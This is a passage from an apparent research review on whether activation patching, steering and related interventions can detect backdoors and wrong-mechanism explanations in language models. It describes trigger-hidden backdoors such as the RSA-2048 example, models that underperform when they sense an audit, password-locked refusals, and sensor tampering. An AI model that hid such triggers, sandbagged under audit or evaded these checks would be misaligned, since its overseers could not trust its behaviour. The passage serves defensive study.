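| Learned direction in the layer 8 MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the running total after layer 8 | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that has no influence on the output by itself. The MLP turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no effect on its output. The direction in the running total hardly depended on such a part, and Makelov and colleagues present it as a success for the method. They also found an even more effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers. A random layer can't contain a learned mechanism, so this is strong evidence that a successful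 patch doesn't show that a layer has one.

In a larger model, GPT-2 XL, researchers found similar directions that change which city the model gives as the Eiffel Tower's location. This may explain why changing a layer can edit a fact that the layer doesn't seem to store.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how a network spreads information over its units, and argue that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the small copying network, the connected part of h3 is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so h3 appears to fail the test, even though everyone agrees it carries the signal.

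This calculation uses the shortened vector without rescaling it, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, the output is exactly 5 and h3 passes, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss larger. But the misleading direction then passes too. Because the network has a single output, every direction that affects the output reduces to the same line once we remove the part that cancels. The example is therefore too small for the test to tell good directions from bad ones, which supports Wu and colleagues' more general point that the test can't serve as a definition.

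Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they count as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage drop in preference can look large when behaviour hardly changes. If a patch lowers the probability a model gives the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the model's preference for that name has halved, but its answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so three with this effect would together change the answer. In the Eiffel Tower experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may have learned only to return the source's answer.

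The two groups agree on most of the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the names experiment, intervening on the MLP changed 4% of the answers, and intervening on the running total changed 70%. The groups disagree about what the weak direction means and how common such directions are. Makelov and colleagues expect to find such a direction in every MLP that lies between two communicating components.

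### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In a natural model, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the wrong reason. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (September 2026), Beiming Liu and Minjie Chen avoided this problem by adding hidden pathways to four existing language models with 124 million to 7 billion weights. A planted unit measures one direction in the activations and switches on only when the value exceeds the highest value on any of their test prompts, plus a margin. The unit therefore stays off on all those prompts, and the models behave as before.

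In one task, the models continued "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is". In the other, they chose "he" or "she" after a phrase like "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations of model, task, layer and pathway. After each successful intervention, they switched off the planted pathways. If the answer changed back, the intervention had worked through the wrong mechanism.

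Methods for spotting such cases can then be scored by AUROC, which here is how often a method gives a wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a genuine one. A value below 0.5 means that the method tends to give genuine successes the higher score.

The obvious method is to measure how far the patched activations lie from natural ones. The two distance measures based on the nearest natural activations scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, and no higher than 0.62 on any task. Patches that succeeded through the wrong mechanism tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often takes a larger change.

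Another measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much natural activations vary in each direction. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.82. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, uses this distance to flag unusual patches and classifies them as pernicious if they also have a large effect. Liu and Chen's results suggest this rule would be unreliable, because it would miss many patches that succeed through the wrong mechanism but stay close to natural activations.

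Liu and Chen's own method looks at what happens after the patch. For every later MLP neuron at the end of the prompt, they record the range of values it takes on natural prompts that lead to the same answer. They then repeat the intervention while holding those neurons within their ranges. With $m$ as the margin between the two answers after the intervention, the score is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(m)\,(m - m_{\text{held}})\big)}{\text{median natural margin}}$$

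If the margin after the patch is 4, holding the neurons within their usual ranges reduces it to 1, and a typical natural margin is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. In this case, activity outside those ranges adds as much to the margin as a typical natural margin.

This score had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 in every model when the pathway consisted of new units, drove one existing neuron hard, or spread its drive over 64 neurons. Liu and Chen acknowledge that these cases are easy, because the pathway pushes individual units outside their ranges, which is what the method checks for. In the hard case, the pathway drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination is unusual. Here the AUROC fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. First moving the later activations towards similar natural patterns raised it to 0.73 to 0.85 in most of these cases, but it stayed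 at chance (0.48) on the pronoun task in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest model.

Distributed alignment search relied heavily on the planted pathways. In the three easy cases on the pronoun task, 81 to 100% of its successes depended mostly on them. On the verb task, where the natural signal is stronger, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 small to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen barred the search from using the directions that carry the real signal, it still succeeded on 8 to 26% of pronoun examples, mostly through the planted pathways.

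Penalising unusual activity in later layers during the search cut the share of GPT-2 small's pronoun successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when the search couldn't use the real signal, 92–100% of the remaining successes still used the planted pathways. Grant and colleagues tried a related penalty that pulls each patched state towards the average natural state with the same values of the variables. It brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy, but they warn that hidden pathways could still remain.

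### Do unmodified models have them?

Liu and Chen applied their score to the same models without planted pathways. For ordinary patching, adding average differences and distributed alignment search, at most 0.8% of successes relied on activity outside the usual ranges for more than a typical natural margin. When they barred distributed alignment search from using the strongest direction in Pythia-6.9B, a model with 6.9 billion weights, none of its 2,232 successes relied on such activity to that extent.

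The exception was Qwen2.5-7B. When Liu and Chen excluded the strongest direction from the search and patched the last word of the prompt, 49 of 154 successes on the verb task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task relied on activity outside the usual ranges. They call these cases only candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they can't confirm that the model never uses this route. Self-repair after holding the neurons could also distort the score.

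The low numbers elsewhere are also weak evidence that wrong-mechanism successes are rare. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94% of them in the easy cases but at most 2.6% in the hard case. Pathways that work through unusual combinations of ordinary values could therefore be common in unmodified models, and the check would miss nearly all of them.

The evidence so far suggests that Wu and colleagues are right that standard patching on simple tasks seldom depends on the more visible kind of hidden pathway. It also seems to support Makelov and colleagues' warning that a search that optimises for the expected answer will often use a hidden pathway if one is available.

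### When the hidden pathway is what you want to find

A hidden pathway is a source of error for someone explaining how a model normally answers, but it is what someone looking for a backdoor wants to find. Liu and Chen's planted units have the same design as the backdoored network with two inputs, whose hidden unit switches on when b exceeds 3. If an intervention set off that backdoor, a method that flags reliance on unusual activity would flag the intervention. The person explaining the model would discard the result, but the person scanning for a backdoor should follow it up.

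As the dead-unit network showed, the result matters to the scanner only if some input can activate the pathway. Liu and Chen kept their units silent only on the prompts they tested, so another prompt might activate one.

A scanner needs an input that activates the same pathway as the intervention, but that input doesn't have to reproduce the experimenter's state exactly. Mishra and colleagues' proof that no prompt produces a steered state exactly therefore doesn't show that the scanner fails. Suppose b could only be a whole number, much as a prompt can only contain whole words. Then h in the backdoored network could be 0, 1, 2 and so on, but never 1.5. Setting h to 1.5 would give the output a + 15, which no input produces. The backdoor would still be real, because b = 4 gives a + 10 and b = 5 gives a + 20.

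Mishra and colleagues are right to warn against treating a successful steering experiment as proof of a weakness that users could exploit. They cite one of Anthropic's trials of suppressing test awareness in Claude 4.5, in which the model misbehaved 8% of the time, compared with almost never in standard tests. We can't tell from that figure whether any real conversation would have the same effect, and their proof doesn't rule out that one would.

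### Searching for an input that reaches the state

The most direct way to check whether an input could produce a given internal state is to search for one. Reconstructing a trigger from a suspicious neuron does this for images. The search is harder with text, because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can.

Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, set up 715 tasks to measure how well such searches work on language models. Their starting point is a method called Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation. It uses the model's weights to estimate which replacement words would raise a target activation, tries the most promising ones, keeps the best and repeats. To keep the text readable, it looks for a text $t$ of $n$ words that maximises

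$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i$$

where $f(t)$ is the target activation, $p_i$ is the probability that the model gives to the $i$-th word, and $\lambda$ sets how much readability counts. Without the second term, the search tends to produce gibberish. Graham and colleagues also tried two extensions. In one, another language model rewrites the candidate texts every 50 steps. In the other, a model that fills in blanks replaces the words that contribute little to the activation.

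The searches did well when the target was a single feature of a sparse autoencoder. For 97.3% of the features, the basic method found text that activated the feature more strongly than text GPT-4o wrote for the purpose, counting only text within a normal range of readability. For 95.1%, it also beat the best examples from a large body of ordinary text. So an activation well beyond the values a feature takes on ordinary text can still be reachable by some input. The searches also corrected some public descriptions of features. They showed that one feature responds mostly to the number 1, while GPT-4o had followed the misleading description when writing its text.

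Backdoor triggers were much harder to find. Graham and colleagues used models with known triggers and, in the main experiment, searched for inputs that produced the unwanted output instead of an internal state. For a model that gives wrong answers after the word "flower", the search found the trigger in 5.1% of attempts. If attempts are independent, 50 would find it about 93% of the time. For the triggers "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", the success rate was 0%. Changing one word at a time gives no sign of progress until the whole phrase is in place, much as setting h2 alone to 1 did nothing in the split network. Another model underperformed when text suggested an audit, and the search failed to find such text too.

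Some of the models had learned to stop refusing when given a password, but the search sometimes got them to comply without it, by changing the question or the task. A tester who saw only the result might think the search had found the backdoor. The tester would be making the same mistake as someone who credits a successful patch to the wrong mechanism, but with an ordinary input.

The results changed when Graham and colleagues gave the search a better target. They trained a probe to recognise the audit trigger in the model's activations, then searched for text that moved the activations in the probe's direction. This text made the model underperform nearly 100% of the time. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which a real tester wouldn't have. Steering or stimulating units could in principle supply a target without such examples, but Graham and colleagues didn't try combining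 either method with the search. Even with that combination, a tester whose search failed couldn't tell whether no input can reach the target or the search was unable to assemble the right password.

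## Can two different mechanisms pass every intervention anyone can run?

The searches for "lovely blooming flower" failed because the right combination of words was too hard to find. Even when nothing is hidden, interventions can fail to show how a network works if two accounts of it predict the same result for every change the experimenter makes. More computing power would help find a hidden trigger, but it can't show which of the two accounts is right.

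### Swaps that an account allows

An explanation of how a network works implies that some activations can replace others without changing the network's answer. *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turns this into a general procedure. The experimenter draws the network as a diagram of steps and the explanation as a simpler diagram, then specifies which parts of the two correspond.

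Under the account in Redwood's example, part A of a network checks whether the first number in the input is above 3, part B checks the second number, and the network combines the two checks with "or". The third number and another part, C, are supposed not to matter. If this is right, an experimenter running the network on (5, 6, 7) can give A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4), since both first numbers are above 3. C can take its activation from any input. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these replacements as are consistent with the account, all at once and with randomly chosen inputs, and compares the network's average score before and after. Each replacement comes from a real input, but the combination can still be unnatural, like the point outside the disc.

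In *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, Scheurer, Thibodeau and colleagues (2023) tested the method on a program they knew adds four digits from left to right, ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3. They wrote 24 accounts of how the program works, one for each order of the digits. All 24 describe the same function, but scrubbing gave them different scores. The correct account had an error of 0, and the error grew with the number of steps an account got wrong. For comparison, randomly shuffling the correct answers gave an error of 68.2.

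A single swap shows why. On the digits 4, 9, 6, 1, the program's first partial sum is 13 and the total is 20. Under an account that starts adding from the other end, the first partial sum is 1 + 6 = 7. If that account were right, we could replace this sum with its value on any input whose last two digits add up to 7, such as 0, 0, 3, 4, without changing the total. But on that input the program's first partial sum is 0, so the total becomes 0 + 6 + 1 = 7 instead of 20.

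Causal scrubbing makes swaps that should not change the network's answer. Interchange-intervention accuracy, the score that distributed alignment search tries to raise, measures how often the network gives the predicted answer after a swap that should change it. Researchers can use this score to test only the explanations that someone has thought of, and the Stanford AI Lab points out that an experimenter who tests the wrong ones may miss the network's actual structure.

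### Two accounts with full marks

Scheurer and colleagues also built a program that both methods fail on. It takes two digits from 1 to 9, x0 and x1, and outputs "true" if 1/x0 is less than 1/x1. Under a rival account, the program checks whether x0 is greater than x1. The two always give the same answer on these inputs, but the program computes two reciprocals that are missing from the account.

Under the rival account, causal scrubbing allows replacing 1/x0 with its value on any other input that has the same x0. The two values are equal, so the replacement changes nothing. When Scheurer and colleagues ran the test with 10,000 random replacements, the rival and correct accounts both had zero error.

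Interchange interventions do no better. The table shows the result of taking the first number's value from a run on (7, 3) and putting it into a run on (2, 5).

| | Program | Rival account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run on (2, 5) | 0.5 < 0.2: false | 2 > 5: false |
| Same run, first number taken from (7, 3) | 0.143 < 0.2: true | 7 > 5: true |

The match holds for all 6,561 combinations of a target pair and a source pair, because taking reciprocals reverses the order of the digits but keeps them distinct. Both accounts therefore get a perfect score.

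Scheurer and colleagues say that the rival account is not specific enough, because it treats the whole comparison as one step and doesn't specify what happens inside it. One reply to their post adds that the method can tell two sorting algorithms apart if the account breaks its algorithm into several steps and the network uses the other algorithm. This works for the sums, where the partial totals differ, but not for the reciprocals, even if we give the rival account a separate step for each number, as *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) does. A step then holds x0 where the program holds 1/x0, and either value can be calculated from the other.

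An unusual input can still separate them. On (−1, 1), the program finds that −1 is less than 1 and answers "true", while the rival account finds that −1 is not greater than 1 and answers "false". The two agree whenever both numbers are positive, so a tester who had only the digits 1 to 9 would never see them differ.

An account can even pass causal scrubbing when it is wrong about the outputs, because scrubbing compares averages. Suppose a program copies a coin flip to its output, and the correct answer is a second, unrelated coin flip. The program is right half the time. To test an account on which the first flip doesn't matter, scrubbing replaces that flip with another random one. The program is still right half the time, so the account passes even though the first flip determines every output. Scheurer and colleagues found less artificial cases in which scrubbing made a program better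 on some inputs and worse on others.

Comparing the outputs one by one would catch this. A reply to the post defends using the average because experimenters often want to explain why a network scores well, and an explanation shouldn't be penalized for leaving out random noise. That is reasonable for explaining a score but risky for detecting a backdoor, which is designed to barely affect the average. Other replies suggest looking for the allowed swaps that do the most damage, which would avoid the cancellation in these examples.

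### Saying how to translate

To compare the program with the rival account step by step, someone has to translate between 1/x0 and x0. Palumbo and colleagues make this translation an explicit part of the account. One mapping reads the network's activations and gives the account's values, and another turns the account's values back into activations. The account then has to meet two requirements:

- Reading the activations after each step should give the value that the account predicts.
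- Writing the account's value into the network should leave the final answer unchanged.

They check each requirement both for single steps and for the whole sequence up to a given step, because small errors can accumulate. Each check has an error rate, which is the share of inputs that fail it.

If any mapping is allowed, the rival account still passes, because the mapping can take the reciprocal. Palumbo and colleagues therefore consider allowing only linear mappings, which for a single number means a straight line. The line 3 − 2h correctly maps the activation 1 to the digit 1 and the activation 0.5 to the digit 2, but it maps 0.25 to 2.5 instead of 4. No straight line can be right for more than two of the nine digits. With a separate line for each of the two numbers, the mapping is right for at most 4 of the 81 possible inputs, an error rate of at least 95%. The correct account needs no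 conversion and has an error rate of zero.

The restriction works only because they also compare the intermediate values. Writing −x into the network in place of 1/x is a linear mapping that preserves every answer, because −x0 is less than −x1 exactly when x0 is greater than x1. An experimenter who checked only the final answers would therefore still find that both accounts pass every test. The restriction also needs enough different inputs. If the digits were only 1 and 2, the line 3 − 2h would read both correctly.

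Palumbo and colleagues found a similar gap in a small transformer they trained to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. Each formula has ten conditions of the form "A or B" about five true-or-false variables, and the network got 99.76% of new formulas right. Thirty-four neurons in its last layer largely determine its answer by checking the formula against some of the 32 possible settings of the variables.

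Two accounts describe these neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of settings and switches on if any of them makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, because some neurons become less active when a particular setting makes the formula true. The figures are upper limits from 95% confidence intervals.

| | Simple lists | Decision trees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers that changed when the account replaced the neurons | 0.3% | 1.3% |
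| Formulas for which the account got the neurons' on-off pattern wrong | 31% | 18% |

Judging only by the answers would favor the simple lists, even though they describe the neurons less accurately. The low figures in the top row also depend on the mapping. Palumbo and colleagues counted a neuron as on above 0.5 but set it to 2 when they wrote an "on" into the network. Without this boost, the share of changed answers rose to 13.5% for the simple lists and 25% for the trees.

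The result can also depend on when two internal values count as equal. Palumbo and colleagues checked an existing account of a network that uses angles to add numbers modulo 113. When they treated two values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, the account matched perfectly. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the error rate for the middle step was 100%.

Finally, self-repair can hide an account's mistakes about two parts holding the same information. To catch such mistakes, Palumbo and colleagues propose replacing many parts in every possible combination, but they concede that nobody can run this check efficiently in its current form.

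### Mappings that fit anything

The copying network from the beginning shows how much a flexible mapping can do. Its two hidden units copy its inputs, and it answers "true" only when both are 1. A strange account of this network is that it works out whether its inputs differ, then answers "true" if the first input is 1 and the inputs are the same. This account gives the right answers, but no unit in the network compares the inputs.

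| Input | Hidden state | Translated into the strange account | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) | (0,0) | first is 0, same | false |
| (0,1) | (0,1) | first is 0, different | false |
| (1,0) | (1,0) | first is 1, different | false |
| (1,1) | (1,1) | first is 1, same | true |

Copying the value "same" from a run on (0,0) into a run on (1,0) changes the account's values to "first is 1, same". These translate back into the hidden state (1,1), and the network answers "true", as the account predicts. The prediction matches the network's answer for all 16 pairs of inputs, whichever variable is copied. The strange account therefore has an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100%, and so does the obvious one, in which the units hold the two inputs.

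A linear mapping can't do this. Patching along fixed directions adds a vector that depends only on the difference between the source's hidden state and the target's. That difference is (−1, 0) both when copying from (0,0) into (1,0) and when copying from (0,1) into (1,1), so the patch adds the same vector each time. The strange account requires the output to rise in the first case, from "false" to "true", and to fall in the second. But the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units, so adding the same vector always changes it by the same amount.

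Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, sufficiently flexible mappings can fit any network to any algorithm. The small example suggests why assumptions are needed. It works because each input produces a different hidden state. If the network stored only the sum of its inputs, (0,1) and (1,0) would produce the same state, and no mapping could recover the first input from it.

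One reply is to allow only linear mappings, as distributed alignment search does with its rotations. But a strictly linear test rejects every account that says the reciprocal program holds the digit x0, which it does in the sense that anyone can recover x0 from 1/x0. Another reply is to test the mapping on inputs that the experimenter didn't use to construct it. A lookup table like the one above would fail because it has no entries for new states, but a simple formula such as 1/x works for new numbers too. Palumbo and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants the work to appear in the account, and not in the mapping, would prefer the account with the reciprocals. This seems right, but it is a preference for simple mappings, and no intervention can show that the simpler mapping gives the network's actual mechanism.

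Whether interventions can identify a single account of the mechanism depends on what the experimenter assumes about how networks store information. This matters less for backdoors, because safety depends on whether the network checks for a trigger, not on whether it stores a digit as x or 1/x. A trigger also changes the output on some input.

### Hidden differences that may be too hard to find

The tester may still be unable to find some differences that matter. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed the general problem in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* He imagines an AI system that predicts what sensors will show after each possible action, and a planner that picks actions with good-looking predictions. A prediction can look good because things will go well or because the action tampers with the sensors. These two cases involve different mechanisms,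 so someone who could detect which mechanism produced a prediction could reject the tampering. Christiano asks whether sufficiently different mechanisms can always be distinguished efficiently, meaning without an impractical amount of computation.

His hardest example comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a whole number $n$ is prime, meaning that only 1 and itself divide it. It raises a smaller number $a$ to the power $n$ and finds the remainder after dividing by $n$. If $n$ is prime, the remainder is always $a$. Most non-prime numbers fail for most choices of $a$, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$.

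The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If $p$ is prime and doesn't divide $a$, then $a^{p-1}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by $p$, and so does $a$ raised to any multiple of $p - 1$. For 3, 11 and 17, the values of $p - 1$ are 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So if $a$ shares no factor with 561, $a^{560}$ leaves remainder 1 when divided by each of the three primes, and therefore when divided by 561. Multiplying by $a$ shows that $a^{561}$ leaves the same remainder as $a$. (This also holds when $a$ does share a factor with 561.) A prime would give the same result, but 561 gives it only because 2, 10 and 16 happen to divide 560.

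Someone who sees only "pass" or "fail" can't tell the two reasons apart, whatever value of $a$ they try. But the intermediate steps give 561 away. The quick way to compute $2^{561}$ is by repeated squaring, which passes through these powers:

| Power of 2 | Remainder after dividing by 561 |
| --- | --- |
| 2^35 | 263 |
| 2^70 | 166 |
| 2^140 | 67 |
| 2^280 | 1 |

Squaring 67 gives 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1, so 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. Modulo a prime $n$, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and $n - 1$. If $r^2$ leaves remainder 1, then $n$ divides $(r-1)(r+1)$, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. But 561 divides 66 × 68 and divides neither 66 nor 68, so it can't be prime. The Rabin–Miller test adds this check to the Fermat test and, with enough random choices of $a$, detects any number that isn't prime.

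Christiano chose this example because he finds it the most discouraging one he knows, even though an internal value that the computation produces anyway reveals the difference between two mechanisms whose outputs agree. Someone had to discover that 67 was the value to look at and why it mattered. People had the Fermat test for centuries before they found, in the 1970s, an efficient test without its false positives. Training could give a network something like the Fermat test without giving anyone a way to find the stronger one. A general method for turning the weaker test into the stronger one, without using any facts about numbers, would have to rediscover that mathematics automatically.

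Christiano knows of no example where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same result and there is no known efficient way to tell them apart, which is some evidence for his conjecture. It also seems odd that a hidden structure could affect behaviour without being detectable. But failing to find counterexamples is weak evidence for such a sweeping claim, especially when nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to say what would count as a counterexample. Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that a formal version of the conjecture is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

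If the conjecture is false, then for some networks no efficient procedure would separate tampering from real success, including any procedure that patches, steers or reads activations. Interpretability can help when a way of telling the mechanisms apart exists but nobody knows how to train a network to use it, not when no such way exists. Christiano argues that training a model to report honestly would fail for the same reason, because the model couldn't learn the distinction either and, in a sense, wouldn't know that it was tampering.

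He considers several ways around this. Developers could make sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task, or at least too hard to happen by accident, and then look for signs that a system is trying to tamper. They could also try to define what it means for a system to know what is going on, and check that their system does. All of these rely on some fact about tampering other than its having a different mechanism.

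### A game with a random trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, 2024) makes one version of the question precise as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker takes a function from a known class and alters it so that its answer changes on one input, the trigger, and stays the same on almost all others. The defender gets a function and an input, and has to decide whether the input is the trigger. The trigger is chosen at random, so the attacker can't pick the one that is easiest to hide.

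This rule can let the defender detect the trigger. Suppose every function in the class answers yes or no, and the defender can learn any of them from 1,000 examples well enough to be right on 99% of random inputs. The defender runs the suspect function on 1,000 random inputs and learns a function from the answers. If the attacker changed at most one input in 100,000, the chance that any of the examples shows a change is at most 1%. If none does, the defender has in effect learned the original function. Because the trigger is random, the learned function has a 99% chance of giving the original answer on it, while the suspect function gives the opposite answer. The defender can therefore detect the trigger by checking whether the two functions disagree, which they do on only about 1% of ordinary inputs.

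So a defender who can learn a class of functions can also defend it. Christiano and colleagues show that the reverse is also true when computing time is unlimited. With realistic limits, defenders can protect some classes that they can't learn efficiently, but they can't protect classes rich enough to let an attacker disguise how a function works, even if they have complete access to the function.

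This rules out a method that works for every network an attacker could make, but not one that works for networks from ordinary training, where no attacker disguises the result. The defender in the example also never looks inside the function. The defender's comparison resembles the one Haselhorst and colleagues make with a clean copy, except that they compare activations rather than answers.

### ARC's work up to 2026

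The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to deal with disguised functions by recording each new structure as training creates it. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a method that sees only the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. Interventions assume full access to the finished network, but ARC's plan also requires access to its training. A model's developer could provide this, but someone scanning a downloaded image classifier usually has no record of the training.

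Since 2025 the group has worked mainly on a more concrete problem, which the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes. The aim is to estimate a network's average output, such as how often it does something catastrophic, by reasoning from its structure instead of running it on many inputs. Running a network on $1/\varepsilon^2$ random inputs and averaging the results gives an expected squared error of

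$$\varepsilon^2 \cdot \operatorname{Var}(M)$$

where $\operatorname{Var}(M)$ is the variance of the output across inputs. ARC's "matching sampling principle" is the conjecture that, for any network, some short explanation of its structure allows an estimate at least this accurate in the same computing time, on average over a range of questions about the network.

The benefit is greatest for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe needs three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so seeing one case would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs. Someone who knows the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million inputs in total, and multiply the results. A backdoor with several conditions, like the yellow triangle and red square, is a similar case if someone can find the conditions.

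Such an estimate must not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a network outputs 1 on 100 inputs, sampling suggests that it always outputs 1. ARC's method would count those 100 and estimate the rest from the network's structure, so good behaviour on them wouldn't count as evidence about a trigger outside them. The explanation also doesn't have to make sense to a person. It could be as large as the network and read by an algorithm.

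The results so far are for simpler cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has an algorithm that estimates the average output of one simple type of network more efficiently than sampling, averaged over random weights. ARC has also started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for such networks. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain structure that the explanation has to describe. *A Mike's-Eye View* says the group doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of finding such structure and using it in an estimate.

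Christiano's question was originally meant to help detect when a network gives a good answer by the wrong mechanism, a goal that is now "mostly on the back burner". The 20% guess is about an idea that nobody has yet turned into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and nobody has found serious evidence for it.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026 and described its work in *Returning to ARC* as depending on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, riskier bet is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the phenomenon, which he puts at "less than 50-50". The Fermat test illustrates the risk, since its exceptions have a good explanation that took much longer to find than the test itself. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI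 systems that broadly surpass humans make its work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a good chance that this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

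## Do interventions give a new kind of evidence or only more tests?

So far, ARC can give its explanations only for simple networks. Testers can already use patching, steering and ablation, and there are two views on what kind of evidence these interventions provide.

On the sceptical view, an intervention is one more test. Each test pairs an input with an internal change, and the experimenter still tries only a sample of the pairs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats patching, ablation and comparisons between a network and a simplified model of it this way, and works out how much a sample of pairs can establish.

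Optimists think interventions can show what causes a behaviour and can cover situations that nobody can construct. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that studying a network's insides would be a way of evaluating it if the methods were trustworthy, because researchers could trace known failures to their source, catch faulty reasoning behind correct answers and predict failures before they happen. Others similarly hope for a "test set for safety" that would show whether a model that looks safe in training will be safe in use. The best argument about situations nobody can construct came in 2019 from Christiano and from Evan Hubinger, who developed it at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance.

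### What a sample of interventions covers

Asiaee writes every interventional result as an average. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution from which the experimenter draws inputs $X$, $\Pi$ the distribution from which the experimenter draws interventions $I$, and $Y$ a score between 0 and 1 for each trial. The claim is then about

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim\mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,]$$

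Changing $\Pi$ changes the claim, even if the network and the explanation stay the same. Suppose an explanation has ten variables, and each trial swaps each variable, with probability $p$, for its value on another input. With $p$ = 0.1, about 35% of trials swap nothing, so they only check that the explanation gives the right answer on ordinary inputs. With $p$ = 0.5, only about one trial in a thousand swaps nothing, and a typical trial swaps five variables. A score of 95% is much stronger evidence for the explanation when $p$ = 0.5.

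Experimenters also tend to watch the results come in and stop when they look good, which makes the usual error margins too narrow. With 1,000 trials, fixed in advance, the simplest formula gives a 95% margin of plus or minus 4.3 percentage points. If the experimenter may stop at any time, Asiaee's simplest valid margin at 1,000 trials is 9.5 points. A more refined method needed 10 to 30 times fewer trials in Asiaee's experiments on handwritten-digit networks and on the names task in GPT-2 small. Some apparent differences between methods had no statistical support.

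None of this extends a result beyond $\Pi$. In the small backdoored network, copying h from other natural inputs always leaves h at 0, so the explanation "this network outputs a" gets a perfect score no matter how many such trials the experimenter runs.

### A trigger that nobody can build

Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the solution to a puzzle that nobody can solve. One such puzzle is to find the two primes whose product is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. This is far beyond current computers, but anyone who has the primes can check them by multiplying. Suppose the model looks for these primes in its input and misbehaves only if it finds them.

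Adversarial training, the usual way to remove bad behaviour, can't remove it from this model. It searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, then penalises that misbehaviour in further training. Here, even a search guided by perfect knowledge of the model could fail to find such an input. But someone may publish the factors one day, and the model may then receive them as input.

The puzzle has held up so far. In 2026 an engineer published a factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit number. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* notes that practical encryption uses numbers more than twice as long, and that the difficulty grows exponentially with length. Later that year, some people speculated that AI companies had found a way to break modern encryption. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026),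 the result affects a different family of methods and does not affect RSA.

The model has to compute internally whether the product matches. An experimenter who finds that value and sets it to "match" sees the bad behaviour without factoring anything.

In the dead-unit network, no input could produce the state that the experimenter set by hand. An input that triggers the RSA-2048 model does exist, because RSA-2048 is not prime and therefore has factors. The experimenter knows this from number theory, despite being unable to find the input. The intervention alone would have looked the same in both cases.

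For other puzzles, we don't know for certain whether a solution exists. A model could have a unit that activates only on a text that a standard scrambling function turns into 512 zeros. Experts strongly expect that such a text exists, but nobody has proved it. Or the unit could activate only on a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture, and nobody knows whether such a proof exists. An intervention would find the dormant unit in each of these models, but it couldn't show whether the unit is a backdoor or something no input can activate.

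### Describing the input instead of building it

Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training to make the search easier. The search can produce a description of an input, which he called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". An overseer judges whether the model would misbehave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if so. Some descriptions must be excluded, because every model fails on "inputs that would make it want to kill everyone".

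Hubinger replaced the ban with probabilities. For a description $A$, the penalty is

$$P(A \text{ fits an input met in use}) \times P(\text{the model misbehaves} \mid A \text{ fits})$$

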